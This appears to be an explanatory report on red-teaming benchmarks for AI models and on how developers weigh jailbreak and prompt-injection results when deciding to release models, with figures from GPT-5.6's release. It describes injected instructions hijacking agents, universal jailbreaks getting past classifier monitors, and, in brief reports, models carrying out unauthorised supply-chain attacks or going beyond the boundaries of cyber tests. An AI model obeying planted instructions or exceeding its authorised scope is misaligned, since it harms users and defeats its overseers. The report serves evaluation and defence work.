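*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve images. An attack method writes prompts for each behaviour, the model answers, and a classifier decides whether the answer carries out the behaviour. For copyrighted text, a program looks for matching passages instead. HarmBench fixes the behaviours and the way answers are judged but not the attacks, so two laboratories that use different attack methods will get different success rates for the same model.

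In *AgentDojo*, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), an agent does ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging accounts. Each security test pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal and plants the attack in something the agent reads. A program then checks the accounts to see whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the user's task. The first release had 97 tasks and 629 security tests. Its developers intended people to add new attacks, but testers often just replay the existing ones.

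Gray Swan, an AI security company, collects attacks from the public. In a spring 2025 competition, participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 of those attempts succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). According to The Decoder, every model broke its own security rules. Zou and colleagues turned the results into a benchmark called ART.

A later competition tested only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacker had to make an agent take a specific harmful action without any sign of it appearing in the agent's final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

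To make a reusable suite, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on every model. Three ways of counting give very different impressions of the same two models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded in the competition | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% |
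| Attacks in the reusable suite that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |

The third row depends heavily on where the attacks came from. The suite contains only 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A suite made mostly of attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look nearly invulnerable.

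A fixed suite can also favour new models. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, failed on 16% of the suite, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But some of the attacks were included because they had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition. At most 369 attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) were chosen this way. Even if all of them beat Gemini 2.5 Pro again, it would still have failed on at least 36% of the remaining attacks, while Gemini 3 Pro would have failed on no more than 19%. Most of the improvement is therefore real, at least against attacks like these.

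Attacks that worked in the competition didn't always work again on the same model, so a regression suite should run each attack several times.

The most recent public results come from Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Gray Swan says it funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. However, external tests are often only partly independent of AI companies. For example, AI companies helped design and sponsor the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

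### Nearly perfect on one suite, mostly broken on another

The clearest evidence against relying on a fixed suite comes from FORK. Man and colleagues tested three models as agents, first without any guardrail, on both AgentDojo and their own FORK-World. The two overlap a good deal, because 459 of FORK-World's 677 scenarios come from AgentDojo. The results below cover the 474 FORK-World scenarios in which a legitimate user gives the agent a task and an attacker interferes:

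| | AgentDojo | FORK-World |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | One fixed attack | Written by a model that adapts to what the agent does |
| What the attacker can change | Content that the agent's tools return | Tool content and the user's message |
| Attempts at each goal | 1 | 5, and any success counts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 failures | 0.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol failures | 0.2% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B failures | 32.7% | 95.0% |

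Judged on AgentDojo alone, the first two models would have seemed almost immune to prompt injection. The two columns differ in more than adaptation, but the extra attempts explain little of the difference. At 0.1% per attempt, five independent attempts would succeed only about 0.5% of the time, while a 66.3% success rate within five attempts implies an average of at least 19% per attempt.

The attacker's access could explain much more. In FORK-World, the attacker can rewrite the user's request before the agent sees it. In one example from Man and colleagues, the user asks about flights and car hire, and the attacker adds a request for a calendar event. An agent that creates the event is doing what its user appears to want, so this attack is much harder to resist than a suspicious instruction in an email. FORK-World also includes scenarios from other benchmarks. Running the adaptive attacker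 on AgentDojo's own scenarios, with access to tool content only and one attempt per goal, would separate these effects.

The results also show that a fixed suite can be hard for models to pass. MT-AgentRisk, another benchmark Man and colleagues used, replays fixed attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns. Sonnet 4.5 failed on 85.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol is safer by this measure, but it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on FORK-World. Which model looks better depends on the kind of attack, so a single suite can't give a general ranking.

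AgentDojo's low scores still correctly showed that Qwen3-Next-80B was much weaker than the other two models. They were less useful for judging how well a defence would hold up. TS-Guard, a published guardrail, cut Qwen's failure rate on AgentDojo to 5.3%, but Qwen with TS-Guard still failed 54.6% of the time on FORK-World.

### Saturation, leakage and ageing

A suite is saturated when the best models do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them. AgentDojo's fixed attack is saturated for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failure rates differ by about one test in a thousand. GPT-5.6 resisted every replayed human attack from a 2025 competition, but GPT-Red found attacks that worked against it. A saturated suite can still be a good regression test, because a new model that fails 3% of it has lost robustness that earlier models had.

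Leakage means that the tests, or close variants of them, get into the model's training. This can happen without cheating. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks that succeeded against its models so that it can fix the weaknesses, but the reusable suite contains some of those attacks. If the company trains on them, its next model's score on that part of the suite will partly reflect practice on the test attacks.

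The usual answer is to keep some tests private. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a suite about national security and public safety, has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. *Fortress* pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless one to detect models that pass by refusing too much. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but withheld most of the attacks. They released 95 that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

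Even a suite that nobody has leaked goes out of date. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* used 1,000 human-written prompts, and the company marked it as deprecated in January 2025. New products also create new kinds of failure. A suite of harmful questions for a chatbot can't show whether a coding agent will follow an instruction in a file comment to install a backdoor.

Dziemian and colleagues plan to renew their suite every quarter through new competitions. This would keep the attacks current but make scores harder to compare over time, because a lower failure rate might mean only that the new attacks are easier. To check for this, the tester can run both versions on the same few frozen models. If those models fail on 20% of the old version and 30% of the new one, then a new model that fails on 20% of the new version has done better than they did.

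### When a private suite stops being external

A secret test suite can still become unreliable if the developer uses its score to make decisions. Suppose a private suite has 200 attacks and the model's true failure rate on attacks of this kind is 10%. The developer tries a series of changes that don't affect the true rate. Each change only re-randomizes the outcomes of ten attacks, so that each of those ten has a 10% chance of succeeding. The developer keeps a change if the score improves and otherwise undoes it. After about 30 changes, the measured failure rate will typically have halved to 5%, and it will eventually reach zero, even though the true rate is still 10% and the developer has never seen any of the attacks.

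If a developer runs a private test suite after every round of co-evolution and picks the checkpoint that scores best, the suite has become part of the training process.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *The Reusable Holdout*. A holdout is data set aside for checking a result. In one experiment, they assigned labels at random, so no rule could predict them with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary holdout to choose variables still got an apparent accuracy of over 60%.

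Their solution, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns. For red teaming, it would need a public suite and a private one with attacks from the same source:

1. The tester measures the model's failure rate on both suites.
2. If the two rates are close, the tester reports only the public one.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the tester reports the private rate with some random noise added.

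The tester also adds a little noise to the threshold. The developer therefore gets a report from the private suite only when the model has overfitted to the public one, and the tester retires the private suite after a set number of these reports. The number of private tests needed grows roughly with the square root of that number, but only with the logarithm of the total number of questions the developer asks. So a developer can check many models with relatively few private tests, as long as few of the models have overfitted.

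The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt (2015), is a simpler rule for leaderboards. A new score appears only if it beats the previous best by a set margin; otherwise the old score stays. In the example with 200 attacks, a margin of three percentage points would require a change to block at least six more attacks than it lets in. A single reshuffle would almost never do that, so the developer couldn't tell which changes to keep. But the scores are also less precise. The error guaranteed by the Ladder shrinks with the cube root of the number of tests, so halving it takes about eight times as many tests, compared with four times for a single test on new data.

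An even simpler approach is to limit how many candidates the developer may submit and answer only "pass" or "fail". Suppose a bad model has a 0.1% chance of passing a private suite, and the developer may submit four candidates, stopping at the first pass. Before submitting the fourth, the developer learns only that the first three failed. The developer could therefore have chosen all four in advance, and the chance of a wrong pass is at most 4 × 0.1% = 0.4%. If the tester instead reports the exact number of successes out of 200, there are 201³, or about 8 million, possible combinations of the first three answers. Each could lead the developer to a different fourth candidate, so the argument no longer gives a useful bound.

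These results suggest some rules. Someone outside the training team should hold and run the private suite. The developer should choose checkpoints with other tests and use the private suite only on release candidates, with a submission limit agreed beforehand. Failed submissions should count towards that limit too.

If the developer needs to see an attack to fix a fault, the tester should move that attack to the regression suite and add a new one to the external suite. The tester should also replace part of the external suite on a regular schedule, even if nobody has seen the attacks, because a long series of scores reveals information about them too.

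Thresholdout and the Ladder keep a score accurate only for new attacks from the same source as those in the test suite, so neither helps against an adversary who invents a different kind of attack.

### Searching for attacks in a standard way

A compromise is to keep the search procedure the same instead of the attacks. Testers use the same method, budget and judge for every model, but the method can write attacks that no developer has seen. HarmBench works this way when testers run the same attack methods on each model.

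In July 2026, FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the DeepSeek test, published a larger example, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It collects 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, such as story settings, appeals to authority and ways of encoding text. These can combine into more than 100 million attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

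They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, 72 in each area. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped any that succeeded on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 other requests per area and applied the same cutoff. They then ran the attacks that passed both screens on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and area if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. The first screen would wrongly drop an attack with a true success rate of 75% only about 3% of the time.

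| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The last two costs, which appear in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), are statistical lower bounds on what an attacker using the same random search would probably need to spend to find a working attack, if one exists. They are not what FAR.AI spent. All four figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attack would cost.

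The standard search also allows comparisons over time. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the expert found about as many on the newer model as on the older one, or more. A single overall score could have hidden both the improvement in biology and the lack of improvement in the other areas.

The zeros don't rule out a large number of universal jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random attacks is a universal jailbreak, the true share could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would be 300,000 in a collection of 100 million. The expert's attacks are some evidence against a share that high, because they were far more effective than random attacks on the weaker models and still found nothing on these two.

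The judge also makes it hard for an attack to qualify. On a sample of 600 answers labelled by people, it missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If those rates held for every attack, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would average a measured rate of

0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023 = 69%,

which is below the 75% threshold. The sample deliberately mixed successes and failures, so the judge may miss fewer successes when an attack is strong. But the counts are probably too low, and a zero doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work on half of all requests. Half could be plenty for someone who needs only one answer.

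More importantly, the search never adapts to the model. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack after seeing the model's response, because running them for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They note that these methods can work especially well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. So a model with no universal jailbreaks still needs testing by a fresh, adaptive attacker.

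A developer can also train against a standard search. Timm and colleagues sensibly suggest using theirs to produce data for improving safeguards, but the model may then resist that search and little else, as happened with the defender that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained on PAIR attacks. A standard search therefore also needs new methods from time to time, and some of them should stay private until the test.

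### What a failure and a pass establish

A confirmed failure on a fixed suite shows that the release candidate has a fault. If the attack is public and old, it also shows that the fault is easy to find, because an adversary only has to copy the attack. FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on this idea. Under the standard, models must resist common jailbreaks using defences that other companies already run in their products. If a model fails, its developer could have prevented the fault with known methods.

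A failed test doesn't show how much harm would follow. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale for judging potential harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much ability it unlocks beyond what other tools offer, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A fixed suite of public attacks mostly finds faults that are easy to discover and use. People still have to judge how much ability a jailbreak unlocks and how widely it applies. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet.

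Passing a fixed external suite shows that the model resisted the suite's attacks, with the judge and number of attempts used. For a regression suite, that means known faults haven't returned, which is worth checking before every release. If the suite is private, little used and drawn from a stated source of attacks, a pass also gives an upper limit on how often new attacks from that source would succeed. In either case, the attack success rate on the suite is only a lower bound on the worst case.

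A fixed suite also can't show by how much a model exceeds the required standard. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for every system it tested, but the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A suite of old attacks could give the same perfect score to a model that takes ten minutes to break and one that takes seven hours.

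## How do developers use red-teaming results when they decide on release?

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 without publishing an attack success rate that the model had to stay below. It used red teaming mainly to find weaknesses to fix, then judged whether its safeguards as a whole were good enough. By then, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had got past the cyber safeguards in every round of its testing and expected more red teaming to get past them again.

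### Three releases in six weeks

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. At each stage of the release, OpenAI published a system card, which is a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers a preview that began on June 26 for a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the general release on July 9. A third card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers new versions of Sol and Luna that went into ChatGPT on August 6.

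| | June preview | July general release | August update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | OpenAI's automated search, with outside testing under way | The same search, four private red teams and AISI | OpenAI, using attack strategies from its own red teaming |
| Fixes and retests | Success of the best automated jailbreak fell from 10% to 0% | OpenAI worked on fixes for the reported jailbreaks but reports no final round in which AISI failed | None reported |
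| Published limit on attack success | None | None | None |
| Other safeguards | Monitoring, account bans, access for trusted partners only | Monitoring, account bans, vetting for the most sensitive uses | The July safeguards, reused |

The figures closest to a last-round result came from GPT-Red, whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. OpenAI added them to the card on August 3, 25 days after the general release. It may have had them earlier, but it didn't include them in its public case for releasing the models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the success rates for indirect prompt injection as 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so only Luna would have met a limit of 3%.

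### Numbers for ability, judgement for safeguards

OpenAI decides on release under its Preparedness Framework, which sets levels of dangerous ability. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below Critical in both. The safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

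OpenAI uses numerical thresholds to help decide which level a model has reached. In August, it gave the new versions four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, each with a threshold based on experts' scores. Sol passed three of the thresholds, so OpenAI kept it at High. For the Critical level, OpenAI used three tests and a majority rule. Sol scored below the threshold on two of them, so OpenAI skipped the third, which could no longer change the outcome.

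OpenAI has published no such rule for attacks. Its Safety Advisory Group receives an internal report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company then determines whether the safeguards are sufficient. One of the jailbreak tests uses attackers that adapt during a conversation, and OpenAI reports the defender's worst-case result instead of an average. Even so, the test seems poorly suited to a numerical limit, because it covers the model without its other safeguards and OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive". With a large attack budget, the result also depends on the grader making no mistakes in any scenario.

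Developers have good reason to treat ability and robustness differently, because a set of biology questions stays the same from one model to the next, while an attack success rate depends on the attacker. Palia and colleagues say that red-teaming results are evidence about the testers' search and don't cover everything an adversary could find. But when developers leave the decision to judgement, outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

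OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though some test results were worse than GPT-5.5's. On the most severe biological requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.2% to 5.7%, while the share of harmless biology requests that the model wrongly refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI calls the rise in unsafe answers a slight regression and relies on other safeguards to catch such answers.

In a clearer case from the August update, OpenAI tested the new Sol in long conversations about self-harm with simulated users who were trying to draw out bad responses. Sol followed OpenAI's policy in 90.1% of its messages, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it anyway, because an online experiment had shown no increase in undesirable responses.

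Both results could be right. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from a conversation as hard as those in the simulation. If the failure rate on those messages rose by 6.6 percentage points, there would be about seven more failures per 100,000 messages overall, which a small online experiment could easily miss. An online experiment with ordinary users is good evidence about ordinary use but weak evidence about the hard cases red teaming is meant to find.

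### Fixing one jailbreak

OpenAI's main concern was universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. It spent computing time equivalent to over 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, searching for them automatically. It then tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks:

| Test | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no jailbreak and no blocking | 83.6% |
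| With the jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, against the first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The test measures what an attacker could get done, so a vague answer doesn't count as a success. The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, so all of the protection in the last two rows came from blocking.

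The 0% applies only to that jailbreak. Another search of the same size would show whether OpenAI had fixed one jailbreak or a whole class of them, but OpenAI doesn't report running one against the repaired system. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted most of the old attacks but often failed against new ones from the same algorithms.

### AISI's repeated tests

Outside testers from four private red-teaming organisations started attacking the system on June 3 and continued for more than a month, testing later versions as OpenAI changed the safeguards in response. Their jailbreaks had to work on several examples, and OpenAI used longer cyber benchmarks to decide which were most urgent. OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before the general release.

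AISI's tests went less well for OpenAI. According to the card, the sequence was:

1. OpenAI gave AISI access to the system and to information that real attackers wouldn't have. AISI could see the exact wording of the rules, the written reasoning of the model that monitors responses, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in.
2. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them. AISI often needed only hours, and the jailbreaks didn't seem to reduce the model's ability on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skills.
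3. OpenAI improved the system in response.
4. AISI tested it again and found more universal jailbreaks. This happened in every round.
5. By the general release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported. AISI expected further red teaming to turn up similar ones.
6. OpenAI released the models and committed to further testing with AISI.

OpenAI says it retests reported jailbreaks after fixing them. It doesn't say that AISI attacked the final version and failed.

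This process is co-evolution with human attackers, and the release came just after a defender update. At that point in the three-attack game, the measured success rate is 5% and the worst case is 60%. If someone had rerun AISI's known jailbreaks on launch day, most of them would presumably have failed. AISI's expectation of finding similar jailbreaks is much better evidence of how well the model would resist a new attacker.

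Repeated rounds could still show whether the fixes are making a difference, if the testers record how long each jailbreak takes to find. Suppose a system has 100 equally hard-to-find jailbreaks, and testers need four hours on average to find the first. If each fix removes one jailbreak, five fixes raise the average to only about 4.2 hours, so they have achieved almost nothing. If the system started with only six jailbreaks, five fixes would leave one and raise the average from four hours to 24. In practice, a fix often blocks related jailbreaks too, and testers get faster as they learn the system, so the times would change less predictably. OpenAI says only that AISI often succeeded within hours, which doesn't show whether the time was rising.

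### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI's case for release relies on several layers of protection and on limits to what the models can do. Sol and Terra have classifiers that monitor each model's internal activity while it writes and pause the answer if it looks dangerous. For all three models, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on cyber or biological risks. If it does, a second model checks the response and can block it. Other systems look for patterns across conversations, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts.

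On a deliberately difficult test set, the two-stage monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky biological cases and 80.6% of the risky cyber cases. OpenAI argues that the 19.4% miss rate for cyber cases is less worrying than it sounds because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attack had five risky steps and the system independently had a 19.4% chance of missing each one, it would miss all five about once in 3,600 attempts.

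But the steps may not be independent. If one jailbreak gets past the monitor at every step or at none, the chance that the whole attack gets past it is still 19.4%. That is why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks. AISI's findings matter so much because they include jailbreaks that worked through long tasks, and the argument about many steps fails for those jailbreaks.

That leaves account bans and the limits of the models' ability. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and build parts of an attack but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. This limit is probably the strongest part of the case for release, because even a model with no safeguards can't give an attacker an ability it doesn't have.

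The evidence is less reassuring for poorly defended targets. OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 describes an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. AISI thought this might mean the model could attack small, weakly protected networks by itself once it had access to them. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company that tested both models, found GPT-5.6 Sol about as capable as GPT-5.5 or slightly more so.

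OpenAI partly made up for the uncertainty by setting stricter cyber safeguards, which block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones did. They also block some harmless work, so people using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

A release decision can also depend on failures that occur without an attacker. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, though it still rarely did. In September, AISI reported that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Such attacks reach their victims through software or services they rely on. Both findings come from tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what the people in charge of it intend. A perfect score against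 jailbreaks and prompt injections wouldn't show that a model passes these tests.

### Was the tested model the one that shipped?

In August, OpenAI ran its cyber ability tests on near-final checkpoints of the new Sol and Luna. It said it had added no training designed to improve cyber skills between those checkpoints and the launched versions. A similar issue had arisen with GPT-5.5, because AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested a "representative launch checkpoint".

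Palia and colleagues say that when the tested and released configurations differ materially, a developer should explain why the result should carry over, test the changed parts again, or limit its claim to the version it tested. OpenAI took the first option with its statement about training. That explanation is reasonable for cyber ability, which is unlikely to jump without training that affects it, though general training can sometimes improve cyber skills too.

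The same explanation would be weaker for resistance to attack. The July and August versions of Sol share a name, and OpenAI kept both in use, the first in Codex and the second in ordinary ChatGPT. On prohibited cyber requests, their failure rates moved in opposite directions:

| Source of the requests | July Sol | August Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Synthetic data | 0.2% | 1.8% |

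Neither version is clearly safer. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Some may also be due to how much reasoning each model did. But a developer who had tested only one version would have been wrong to assume the same rates for the other.

OpenAI released the new Sol in August with the July safeguards, and it reports no outside attack on that combination. Those safeguards include classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI says it has to train and tune these separately for each model because the patterns differ. It doesn't say in the August card whether it retuned them for the new Sol, and it gives no new results for the monitoring system. They may work just as well without retuning if the two versions are similar enough, and an older classifier that doesn't read internal activity still checks conversations.

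The settings used in testing also matter. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning because most people use the model that way. Paying users can choose the level, so an adversary could pick a higher one if that made an attack easier. More reasoning might equally make the model safer, so developers should test its effect before release.

Some differences between the tested and released systems are deliberate. In one project on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with certain guardrails removed and switched off some protections so that AISI could probe the others. Removing one layer lets testers learn whether the next would hold alone, but the success rate they measure doesn't apply to the full product. The practice also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond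 the intended boundaries of cyber tests, and some cyber tests use lowered safeguards.

### Repair after release

OpenAI treats red teaming of its Atlas browser as ongoing maintenance. Atlas includes an agent that can read web pages, click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to plant instructions for this agent. Like GPT-Red, the attacker tests and revises drafts of its instructions before choosing a final version.

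In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the malicious email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

The attacker found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against its best automated attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the new version to every Atlas user. The company plans to keep repeating this process and to add techniques that it sees real attackers using.

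Each round's results are useful even if they don't support a claim about the worst case. A successful attack gives OpenAI something to fix, and a run of failed attacks suggests that the attacker needs more training or a different approach. OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely, so there is no last round whose result could decide release. It also advises Atlas users to restrict which logged-in accounts the agent can use, check carefully before approving important actions and give specific instructions.

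Continuing repair makes testing harder because each new version is another release candidate. A fast fix protects users sooner but leaves less time to check whether the new version has reopened an old weakness. OpenAI gives no attack success rate from before or after the update, and doesn't mention testing the new agent with a fresh attacker. A regression suite would run quickly and catch some reopened weaknesses. The slower test with a fresh attacker could start when the fix goes out, if the developer is ready to withdraw the fix.

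OpenAI planned to run automated red teaming throughout GPT-5.6's deployment and to have a rapid response team for new jailbreaks. To study prompt injection, Anthropic uses outside red teamers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting faults.

### The case for releasing on imperfect evidence

Davies reported that AISI found jailbreaks for every system it tested. If developers waited until nobody could find a jailbreak, they might never release a capable model. Those who want to release models must decide how to limit the harm from weaknesses they haven't found.

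One way developers use the results is to limit the first release to fewer users. In June, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient only "for the preview period", when only a small group of partners whose identities the government knew could use the models. Outside testers kept working, and the general release followed 13 days later. A preview reduces the number of people who could misuse a model and makes it easier to trace anyone who does. But trusted partners have little reason to attack the model, so the useful evidence from the preview period came from the red teams, and two weeks without incident among partners provided almost no evidence of how the model would hold up against attackers.

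After the general release, OpenAI restricted the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities to vetted users. Approved researchers can do some work that the ordinary safeguards would block, but monitoring and the strictest bans still apply. A jailbreak can still unlock those abilities for other people, so vetting doesn't replace robust safeguards. But it allows the ordinary safeguards to be stricter, because people with a legitimate need can get access another way.

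Delaying a release also has downsides. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so early access lets defenders repair their systems first. It adds that this advantage may shrink as models improve. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, attackers will soon get similar abilities from open-weight models, whose use developers can't monitor, and holding back a closed model for a year would mostly deprive defenders of time to fix their systems.

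That argument supports a limited delay better than no delay at all. If a month of use brings benefits worth B, and another month of testing would lower the chance of a disaster costing D by q, then waiting is worthwhile when

q × D > B.

If B is $1 billion and D is $1 trillion, the extra month only has to lower the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. These figures are invented. In practice, the hard part is estimating q. Red teaming can show that another month would probably uncover more jailbreaks, but nobody can reliably say how much fixing them would reduce the chance of a disaster.

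Palia and colleagues suggest that a developer who decides to accept such uncertainty should record who is responsible, why the uncertainty is tolerable, and what restrictions, monitoring and incident response plans apply. The record should also include when the approval expires and what would trigger a new review. OpenAI's public summary of the GPT-5.6 safeguards covers the restrictions, monitoring and response in detail. It doesn't identify an individual, set an expiry date or specify what finding would make OpenAI withdraw the models, though the longer internal report may do so.

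### Where repair comes too late

Monitoring and quick fixes work best when harm builds up gradually. If criminals use a jailbreak for fraud at a steady rate, fixing it after three days instead of 30 prevents 90% of the harm over those 30 days. Monitoring and quick fixes help less when an action is hard to undo. For example, fixing the agent that sent a letter of resignation doesn't retract the letter.

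The problem is worst when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose a jailbreak has a 1% chance each day of leading to one. The chance that the catastrophe happens before the developer closes the jailbreak is

1 − 0.99ᵗ,

where t is the number of days the jailbreak stays open:

| Time until the fix | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% |
| 30 days | 26% |
| A year, with no fix | 97% |

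Faster repair greatly reduces the risk, but even a three-day repair leaves a 3% risk of harm that no later fix can undo. For harms like this, developers have to rely more on evidence gathered before release. OpenAI argues that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so there would be several chances to refuse requests or ban the account. If that is right, the daily risk from any one jailbreak is far below 1%. But the argument depends on monitoring to detect the user early enough, and a universal jailbreak may defeat that monitoring too.

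Publishing a model's weights removes most of these protections. The developer can't monitor private copies, ban their users or make anyone install a fix, so the last row of the table applies. Some developers try to build protection into the weights by removing dangerous material from the training data. In a study of open-weight protein models, AISI found that this worked and was selective, but that further training might undo it. A release test for open weights therefore has to include attackers who can retrain the model. The developer also has to decide before release how much risk to accept from undiscovered attacks, since it can't take the model back.
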